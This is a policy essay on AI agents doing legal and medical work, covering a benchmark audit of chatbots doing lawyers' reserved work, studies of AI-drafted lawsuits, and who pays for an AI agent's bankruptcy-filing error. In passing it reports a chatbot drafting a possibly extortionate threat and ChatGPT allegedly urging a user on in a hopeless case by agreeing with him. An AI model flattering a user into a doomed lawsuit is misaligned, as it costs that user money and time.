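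The researchers tested 23 models: six commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 17 that anyone can download, the oldest from 2023. Each model received every request six times, three of them with the user's state included. Another AI model labeled the 26,910 responses using rules written for each case, and classed 58.4% of them as reserved legal work. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1.

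Newer models crossed the line more often, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. In the audit, newer models also referred people to lawyers less often, but that decline is weaker and could be due to chance. The decline within a conversation is clearer, with referrals becoming less common after the first answer for 22 of the 23 models.

A company's policy probably explains some of the differences. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its Claude models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did reserved work 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. But Fable 5 was the company's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free one, so policy may not account for the whole gap.

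The researchers wrote every request to invite reserved work, so the 58.4% figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations about law. The test also counts correct and invented citations the same way, and a chatbot that gave everyone perfect legal advice would score 100%. The rising rate shows that models have become more likely to do a lawyer's work in response to such requests, which could mean more harm, more help or both.

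The labels are also imperfect. The labeling model's agreement with each of two researchers was about 0.6, compared with 0.78 between the researchers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good enough to show a broad trend but not to rank models with similar scores. Courts might also disagree with some of the labels, since the rules come from decisions about people.

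### What four lawyers thought of the answers

Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each for quality. One specialized in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury. Nobody reviewed the bankruptcy or family law conversations.

The lawyers mainly complained that chatbots answered before getting enough information. For example, some didn't ask about neurological injuries from a car accident. One personal injury lawyer said clients tend to mention broken bones and leave out symptoms that seem less serious. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested methods such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the family's finances, because some people do better by selling the house themselves.

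Some of the advice could have caused serious trouble. One chatbot drafted a threat to report an insurer to a state regulator, which a lawyer thought might count as extortion. Others listed too few documents for an immigration application, which the government might then reject or deny. The immigration lawyer objected when an OpenAI model asked about arrests and overstayed visas, because a lawyer's duty of confidentiality would not protect the answers. The lawyers liked parts of the advice, such as lists of resources and encouragement to seek help.

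Several of the worst examples come from models that were surpassed long ago. DeepSeek's small 2023 chat model recommended a document that doesn't exist, and the threat to the insurer came from Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model. But the foreclosure lawyer's criticism also covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Gemini Pro model, all from 2026. Their developers have improved on those models too, though more legal knowledge doesn't by itself improve a model's questions.

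The test made chatbots' questions less useful than they would be in practice. The simulated user sent the same three messages no matter what the chatbot said, so a chatbot that asked for a missing fact never got the answer a real user might have given.

A bigger limitation is that the lawyers had nothing to compare the answers with. A hurried legal aid lawyer might also forget to ask about headaches after a crash, and a homeowner with no help might never learn that bankruptcy can delay a sale. The review shows that chatbots often fall short of what these lawyers consider good practice, but not that users would have done better without them.

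The court cases behind the test provide some evidence of harm from human advisers. Immigrants who relied on unlicensed helpers have missed deadlines and been deported, and some have faced criminal charges for false claims in their applications. In the Ohio case, the audit records the harm as a couple paying for a court paper no lawyer had checked. That put their home at risk, but it doesn't show that the paper was bad.

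### Trained people without a law degree

The best evidence that legal advice doesn't have to come from a lawyer is from research on people rather than AI. In *Unauthorized Practice*, Engstrom and Knowlton (2026) reviewed nearly a century of research on nonlawyers, including studies that compared them with lawyers, and concluded that specially trained nonlawyers can provide high-quality legal help, sometimes better than lawyers do. They also mention significant evidence that unsupervised nurse practitioners provide good care.

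A 2003 study by Richard Moorhead, Avrom Sherr and Alan Paterson compared lawyers and nonlawyers doing the same kinds of legal aid work in England and Wales. The nonlawyers generally did better, and specialization predicted quality better than professional status did. Someone who handles housing cases all day will know things about eviction that a general lawyer doesn't.

Home buyers in northern New Jersey usually hired lawyers to complete a purchase, while those in the south of the state often used nonlawyers. In 1995 the state's supreme court found that fees were lower in the south and allowed the southern practice to continue.

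This research counts against the claim that only lawyers can give competent legal help. It is weaker evidence that AI agents can, because the nonlawyers in these studies mostly had training or experience, and many worked for organizations that could supervise them. An agent may know much more law than they do but still fail to notice that a client is confused or is leaving something out. A general-purpose agent also isn't a specialist in the sense that Moorhead and his colleagues meant, although a developer could build one that was.

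Rhode and Ricca (2014) confirmed the FTC's point that complaints about unauthorized practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. Most enforcement officials also reported few cases of serious injury to consumers in a given year. Either unlicensed advice rarely does serious damage, or the people it damages don't report it. Immigrants in particular have reason to avoid officials, and those who have been deported can't easily complain.

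Utah's sandbox for legal businesses, which opened in 2020, collects complaints more systematically. It lets approved firms use nonlawyers, outside investors and software in ways the usual rules forbid. Its public reports have shown about one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. This low rate is reassuring, but customers can complain only about bad advice they recognize. Many of the firms also employ lawyers, so the figure is weak evidence about software working alone.

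Engstrom and Knowlton ask why reformers should have to prove that nonlawyers are safe when the profession never had to prove that its monopoly was necessary. They have a point about trained nonlawyers, since there is now a good deal of evidence about them. For AI agents, it seems reasonable to expect more proof from the developer, which has the conversation records and can run tests that outsiders can't.

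### Lawsuits written with AI

Many more people have brought federal lawsuits without a lawyer since ChatGPT appeared. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and there was hardly any in patent or securities cases.

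They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, but 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably has too few from self-represented litigants, so the true share for self-represented litigants may be higher. Kalish seems to apply this result to self-represented litigants alone when he puts AI writing at more than 18% of their filings.

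The extra cases don't seem much weaker than the old ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools spread and 63% afterward. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. Clear wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites the paper as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court, and perhaps win. The settlement figures fit that reading, since many plaintiffs sue to get a settlement, but the court data don't show whether the terms were good for them.

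In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared self-represented plaintiffs with each other and reached a less encouraging result. The study covers 12,842 complaints in civil rights and a broad category of other statutory claims. Cohen-Sasson flagged a complaint as probably AI-written if it scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models favor. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this test. After subtracting their share, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints written without a court form show signs of AI drafting.

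The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the unflagged ones. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won only 3 of the 47 flagged cases that had a clear judgment (6.4%), compared with 8.4% of the unflagged ones, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion about win rates.

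The two studies can be reconciled. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point. Shah and Levy could easily miss a change that small in a before-and-after comparison.

The reason the flagged complaints did worse is less clear. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than it can discover what happened to the user. A chatbot that agrees with its user may also encourage them to pursue a hopeless case, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Dela Torre. Or the cases may have been weak from the start, and people turned to AI because no lawyer would take their case. Cohen-Sasson can't separate these explanations. The study also covers only cases that have ended, and weak cases tend to end first.

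A dismissal isn't always a harm caused by AI. The chatbot may not have harmed a plaintiff who would otherwise have written a worse complaint. If she would otherwise not have sued, she has lost her time and usually the $405 filing fee, but she has also had the chance to be heard. The clearest losses may fall on courts and opposing parties. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI tools spread. Nippon's complaint about Dela Torre's dozens of motions describes the same burden on an opponent.

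These extra filings are one reason to doubt that easier drafting will make justice cheaper. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that better AI won't by default help people get the legal results they want at lower cost, because of licensing rules, the need for human oversight, and the adversarial nature of law. If both sides can write motions easily, each may just have more to answer. The court data are consistent with this, as docket entries per case rose 38% in self-represented cases and 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

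### People who would otherwise do nothing

The argument about adversaries applies less well to defendants who wouldn't otherwise have responded. Engstrom and Knowlton report that in several places, 90–95% of debt collection cases end in a default judgment, which the creditor wins because the defendant doesn't respond. In eviction cases the rate is often 20–40%. Some of these defendants had a good defense. An audit of 100 debt cases in one county court found that 15 contained significant errors that should have prevented a default judgment.

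For these defendants, even a mediocre answer written by an AI agent could be a large improvement, because it would at least require the creditor to prove its case. The federal studies can't show this effect because they mostly concern plaintiffs, and Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants in federal court has fallen slightly. Most eviction and debt cases are in state courts, where nobody has published comparable figures on AI.

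An older experiment suggests that help with paperwork can't fully replace a lawyer. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy (2013) studied 129 tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All of them could get help with their forms and some coaching, and a randomly chosen half were also offered a lawyer to represent them. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

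An AI agent that drafts a tenant's response gives help similar to the lesser form in that experiment. The result suggests that a good draft is no substitute for a lawyer who negotiates with the landlord and appears in court. But every tenant in the study got some help, so it can't show whether forms and coaching were better than nothing. The lawyers were also experienced housing specialists, whom a tenant is unlikely to find by calling an ordinary law firm.

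### Patients and clinicians

Experiments on AI advice are better in medicine than in law. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treatment at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

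When researchers gave them the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people without a chatbot. Users often left out important details, and when a model suggested several conditions, they didn't always pick the right one.

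This looks much like the problem the four lawyers noticed. A professional draws the facts out of a client who doesn't know which ones matter.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all 2024 models that newer ones have since overtaken. Newer models may be better at asking questions, so the specific percentages are out of date. The participants were also reading about imaginary illnesses, and someone with real chest pain might describe it either more or less carefully than they did. The gap between the information a model can provide and what its user learns from it is still worth measuring for every new model.

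AI did better as a clinician's assistant in Kenya. In 2025, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during a visit and flagged possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than those without it.

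The clinicians wrote down their own conclusions before seeing the AI's comments, which probably reduces automation bias. But the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward, and OpenAI helped run it even though it tested OpenAI's own product. Newer models are better than this one too, but here that makes the result more encouraging, because a better model might catch more errors.

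The two medical studies are compatible, because a trained clinician can supply the facts and reject a bad suggestion, while a patient may be unable to do either. This difference gives some support to the FDA's decision to regulate software for patients more strictly than software for clinicians.

### The missing comparison

The Kenyan study is the best evidence here for the assistant view. UPLBench supports part of the unlicensed-practitioner view, because it shows that commercial chatbots regularly do work that courts reserve for lawyers. Its small review of quality gives some reason for concern, but not enough to justify a ban. The research on nonlawyers favors the own-license view, at least for agents that can show the same kind of specialized competence as trained people. The stable outcomes in federal court and the number of people who now lose by default give some support to the tool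 view. The Oxford trial is evidence against it, since users did no better with an AI tool than without one.

Nobody seems to have compared a current AI agent with all the realistic alternatives for the same legal problem. A researcher could randomly assign tenants facing eviction to a lawyer, a trained nonlawyer, an AI agent or the court's usual instructions, and compare how many in each group kept their homes. Legal aid offices already turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help, so a trial among those people wouldn't have to take a lawyer away from anyone. The trial would need roughly 400 tenants in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points.

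Rare errors would be as hard to detect in such a trial as in the first stages of Utah's prescribing pilots. The later stages may eventually reveal rare errors in medicine, but the pilots do not randomly assign any patients to ordinary care.

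## Who pays for the same mistake under each category

In this hypothetical case, a woman with heavy credit card debt pays a company $200 to have its AI agent prepare and file her bankruptcy petition. She owns a car worth $12,000 and owes nothing on it. Some states let people in bankruptcy choose between two lists of exemptions, which are the property they can keep. The agent picks the list that doesn't protect her car, although the other would have protected its full value. She skims and signs the papers. The trustee sells the car to pay her creditors, and the case closes before anyone tells her about the second list.

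Her loss is the same on all four views of AI agents, but what she can recover ranges from nothing to more than $14,000.

### The agent as a tool

Leaving aside the federal rules for bankruptcy petition preparers for now shows what the tool view gives her under ordinary law.

She has a good argument that the agent's design was defective, because the agent could easily have compared the two lists before choosing. But she has lost only money, so in most states the economic loss rule blocks a product liability claim. Product liability also covers damage to property, but the car wasn't damaged, since it runs as well as before and only its owner has changed.

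That leaves her contract with the company. If the company's terms of use limit damages to the fee, she gets $200, and if they disclaim every promise about the agent's work, she may get nothing. She could also sue for careless misinformation, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada, but many American courts would probably reject the claim because her bankruptcy isn't a business transaction. The FTC or a state attorney general could act if the company falsely advertised the agent as equal to a bankruptcy lawyer.

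The developer was in the best position to prevent the error, since the debtor who signed the papers didn't know how exemptions work.

### The agent as a lawyer's assistant

If a lawyer sells the same $200 service and uses the agent as an assistant, the debtor can sue him for malpractice. She has to prove that he was careless and that she would otherwise have kept the car. The second point is easy to prove here because the right list covered the car's full value. He may owe her the whole $12,000, which is 60 times his fee.

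Vicarious liability doesn't extend to software, so the lawyer could argue that he supervised the agent carefully. That defense looks weak for this mistake, because choosing the exemptions is one of the few steps in a simple bankruptcy that call for legal judgment, and he could have checked the choice in minutes. The state bar could also discipline him, and the bankruptcy judge could make him return an unreasonable fee.

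This is good for the debtor, but it makes the $200 price hard to keep. If the agent made a $12,000 mistake in one petition out of 100 and the lawyer caught none of these mistakes, he would owe an average of $120 per client, more than half his fee. He would have to check the work, charge more or go without insurance. Most states allow lawyers to go uninsured, but an uninsured lawyer might not be able to pay the debtor.

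### The company as an unlicensed practitioner

In most fields, a ruling that the company practiced without a license would help the debtor little. She might get her $200 back, or $600 under Missouri's statute, which triples the fee. The statute gives her two years to sue, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri quoted it in the LegalZoom case. After that, the state can collect the $600 for its treasury. The criminal fine is at most $100. To recover the value of the car, she would have to prove negligence, and the missing license usually doesn't prove it.

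Bankruptcy is an exception because Congress wrote a much stronger remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty for persons who negligently or fraudulently prepare bankruptcy petitions*, a court must order a preparer who breaks the rules to pay:

- the debtor's actual damages;
- $2,000 or twice the fee, whichever is greater;
- the debtor's reasonable legal fees for seeking the money.

The hypothetical debtor could therefore recover $14,000 plus her lawyer's fees. She would have to show that the company broke the preparer rules and that she lost the car as a result, but not that its work fell below a professional standard. Those rules bar preparers from giving legal advice, including on whether a debtor can keep a car. Calling the agent a tool probably wouldn't help the company, at least in courts that follow *Reynoso*, where software also chose the exemptions.

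The trustee and creditors also have a reason to act for her. If one of them asks the court to award her damages, the preparer must pay that person an extra $1,000 plus legal fees. The court can cancel the preparer's fee, fine it up to $500 for each violation, and ban it from the business. If the preparer hid its identity, the court must triple the fines.

The sums in actual cases tend to be smaller. *United States Trustee v. Brown (In re Martin)* describes an earlier ruling against Pamela Brown, who had also charged $200 and applied exemptions for a debtor. The judge let her keep $100 and fined her $200. In *Wynns v. Adams* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2010), the preparer appealed an order to pay two sets of clients $2,000 each. In a 2025 case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina, the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that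 polices bankruptcy cases, asked for a $6,000 fine, $2,000 for the debtor and forfeiture of the preparer's $2,605 fee.

Collecting a larger award could be difficult, because a company that ignores a lawsuit may also ignore the judgment. The Ninth Circuit listed five other cases that the company behind the Ziinet software lost by default because it never appeared in court.

A regulator could have prevented the invented error by testing the agent and stopping the company before the debtor paid. Without the agent, the debtor might have chosen the wrong list herself or never filed.

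### The agent or its firm with a license

A licensed firm would probably owe the debtor reasonable care, much as a lawyer does, so she could sue it for negligence and seek the full $12,000. The regulator could suspend the agent, and would also have had a good chance to catch the flaw beforehand, because an examiner can work out the better exemption list for each of a thousand imaginary debtors and compare the agent's choices.

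But a license helps her only if someone can pay. The regulator could require the firm to have insurance or a bond, which is another company's promise to pay customers up to a set amount if the firm doesn't.

Utah already does this for online contract pharmacies. The Utah Administrative Code's *Qualifications for Licensure* requires them to show that they have liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence, with a policy limit of at least $3 million. Even this much coverage might be too little for an AI agent. A $3 million policy would pay for 250 cars like the debtor's. If the insurer treated one flaw in the agent as a single occurrence, the $1 million limit would pay for only 83.

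The state is unlikely to pay the difference. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promised to hold that office and the state's licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

A license could reduce what the debtor recovers. The preparer rules don't apply to a debtor's attorney, and the Bankruptcy Code's definition of "attorney" includes a corporation authorized to practice law. A licensed AI firm could therefore argue that it is an attorney. If it won, the debtor would lose the extra $2,000 and would have to prove carelessness. The argument might fail if the license only covered filling in forms.

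### A wrong dose instead of a wrong exemption

Now suppose the $200 agent gives medical advice. It tells the same woman to take too much of a drug, and she gets a $12,000 hospital bill.

The answer changes most under the tool view, because she has a physical injury and the economic loss rule no longer bars her claim. If she proves that a defect in the agent caused the injury, she can recover the hospital bill, lost wages and compensation for pain. The developer might argue that a wrong dose is bad information rather than a defective product, as in the European case about horseradish.

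If AI agents are regulated as assistants, a doctor who approved the dose would be liable for malpractice. But some states limit compensation for pain in malpractice cases and not in product liability cases, so the patient could get more from the developer than from the doctor.

If the agent is regulated as an unlicensed practitioner, she can no longer rely on the bankruptcy statute or claim the $2,000 it provided. She has to prove negligence, although in New York the missing license would count as initial evidence of it.

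The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but nobody knows whether an AI company would have the same responsibility if its AI were licensed to prescribe. Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

| View | Whom she sues | What she must prove | What she could recover for the car | Who can fine or stop the seller | With a wrong dose instead |
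|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The company or the developer | A broken promise or careless misinformation | Often nothing, or the $200 fee | The FTC or attorney general, mainly for false claims | A product liability claim for the whole injury |
| Assistant | The supervising lawyer | Carelessness that cost her the car | $12,000 | The state bar; the judge can order a refund | A malpractice claim against the doctor, with limits in some states |
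| Unlicensed practitioner, in most fields | The company | That it did reserved work | $200, or $600 in Missouri | The state | A negligence claim, easier to prove in New York |
| Unlicensed practitioner, in bankruptcy | The company | That it broke the preparer rules and this cost her the car | $14,000 plus legal fees | The bankruptcy court | Does not apply |
| Own license | The licensed firm | Carelessness that cost her the car | $12,000, if the firm can pay | The licensing body | A negligence claim, again only as good as the firm's insurance |

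### Terms of use and arbitration

A company's terms of use protect it better if its agent is classed as a tool than as a practitioner, which gives the company another reason to call it a tool. Legal ethics rules generally forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client. Many courts also refuse to enforce a patient's advance waiver of negligence claims, as California's supreme court did in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). Software companies face no such general rule, though North Carolina has one for legal document websites.

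Many terms also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* have one, with some exceptions. The debtor keeps her claim under such a clause, but a small claim may not be worth bringing. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration over Missouri's $600, though she might over $12,000.

Customers with small claims usually join a class action, as LegalZoom's did in Missouri. But in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court let companies enforce arbitration clauses that rule out class actions. Under such a clause, Todd Janson, who paid LegalZoom $121.95 for a will, might have had to pursue his claim alone.

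Arbitration clauses don't bind officials who never agreed to them, so an attorney general can still sue, and the trustee in the debtor's bankruptcy could probably ask the court to award the debtor damages. A person or company that never used the agent, such as Nippon Life in its suit against OpenAI, isn't normally bound either.

### Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Under it, a court cannot treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Whether the law covers the output of an AI model is disputed.

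Section 230 doesn't protect content that a company is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part." A developer can argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request, but the usual answer is that the model composes something new. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond what the law protects. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to explicitly exclude generative AI from the protection, but it did not become law.

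Section 230 fits the bankruptcy case poorly. The debtor supplied the information about her debts and her car, but the agent chose the exemption list. It also filed the petition, which is more than publishing information. The company would have a better defense if the agent had shown her a lawyer's web page that recommended the wrong list, because then somebody else would have made the mistake. Section 230 wouldn't help a supervising lawyer in either case, since the debtor would be suing him over his own carelessness.

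### Insurers and AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover its mistakes by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent" coverage of hacking losses some 20 years ago. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

Insurers worry that AI will repeat one error many times. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted camera system on a production line approves thousands of defective units before anyone notices. If the bankruptcy agent cost 5,000 people a $12,000 car each, the losses would total $60 million. Insurers also have little history to base a price on.

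In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it was too early to tell how many insurers would use them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told the magazine that she expected insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly. She also thought some might instead charge extra for the risk, because broad exclusions could drive customers away.

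These exclusions matter more to the patient than to the debtor, because a general liability policy mainly covers injuries and property damage, and the debtor suffered neither. Her claim belongs under a professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in professional work.

Insurers are also adding exclusions for AI claims. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion it called "absolute" for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Rough Notes lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among other insurers whose wording restricts AI claims. Among professionals, law firms could be affected first, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*.

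Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that a law firm whose policy excludes generative AI may have no coverage when its misuse of AI harms someone. Even without an exclusion, an insurer might argue that a lawyer who relied on unchecked AI work never provided a "professional service." This is a serious problem for the assistant view because, if that argument succeeded, the clients of the least careful supervisors would lose the insurance when they need it most. But Crawford adds that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer.

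Some companies now sell insurance written for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions a policy from the startup Armilla, offered with Lloyd's of London. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI system (Fortune, 2026).

The insurer Cowbell will offer a policy for American businesses that use AI agents from January 1, 2027. It applies to events such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists claims by outsiders that the policy may cover, including discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include a customer's purely financial loss, so a bankruptcy company with this policy might not be covered for the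 debtor's car.

### One agent in several categories

A single AI system can fit several of these categories. Doctronic has separate terms for its free AI tools, its doctors' visits and its prescription renewals in Utah. The free tools look like a product. The renewal system has Utah's permission, and it was also a supervised assistant while a doctor was approving every renewal. Pennsylvania might accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license if the same system chose a dose for a patient there.

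The categories overlap because product law covers the agent's design, malpractice law covers a professional's care, and licensing law covers permission to do the work. An agent can be badly designed, carelessly supervised and unauthorized at the same time. The bankruptcy statute expressly leaves other laws against unauthorized practice in force, and the company behind Ziinet broke both the statute and those laws.

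An agent can also change category during one conversation. It gives information when it explains what exemptions are, gives advice when it picks a list of exemptions for the debtor, and acts for her when it files her petition.

Suppose a developer built the bankruptcy agent, a startup sold the service, and a lawyer paid by the startup signed every petition without reading it. The debtor could sue the lawyer for malpractice. She could also argue that he wasn't really acting as her lawyer and that the startup was an unlicensed preparer. The state bar could discipline him for helping the startup. Whoever paid her might then try to recover some of the money from the developer, depending on their contract. She could collect the $12,000 only once, but if one party couldn't pay, she could seek it from another.
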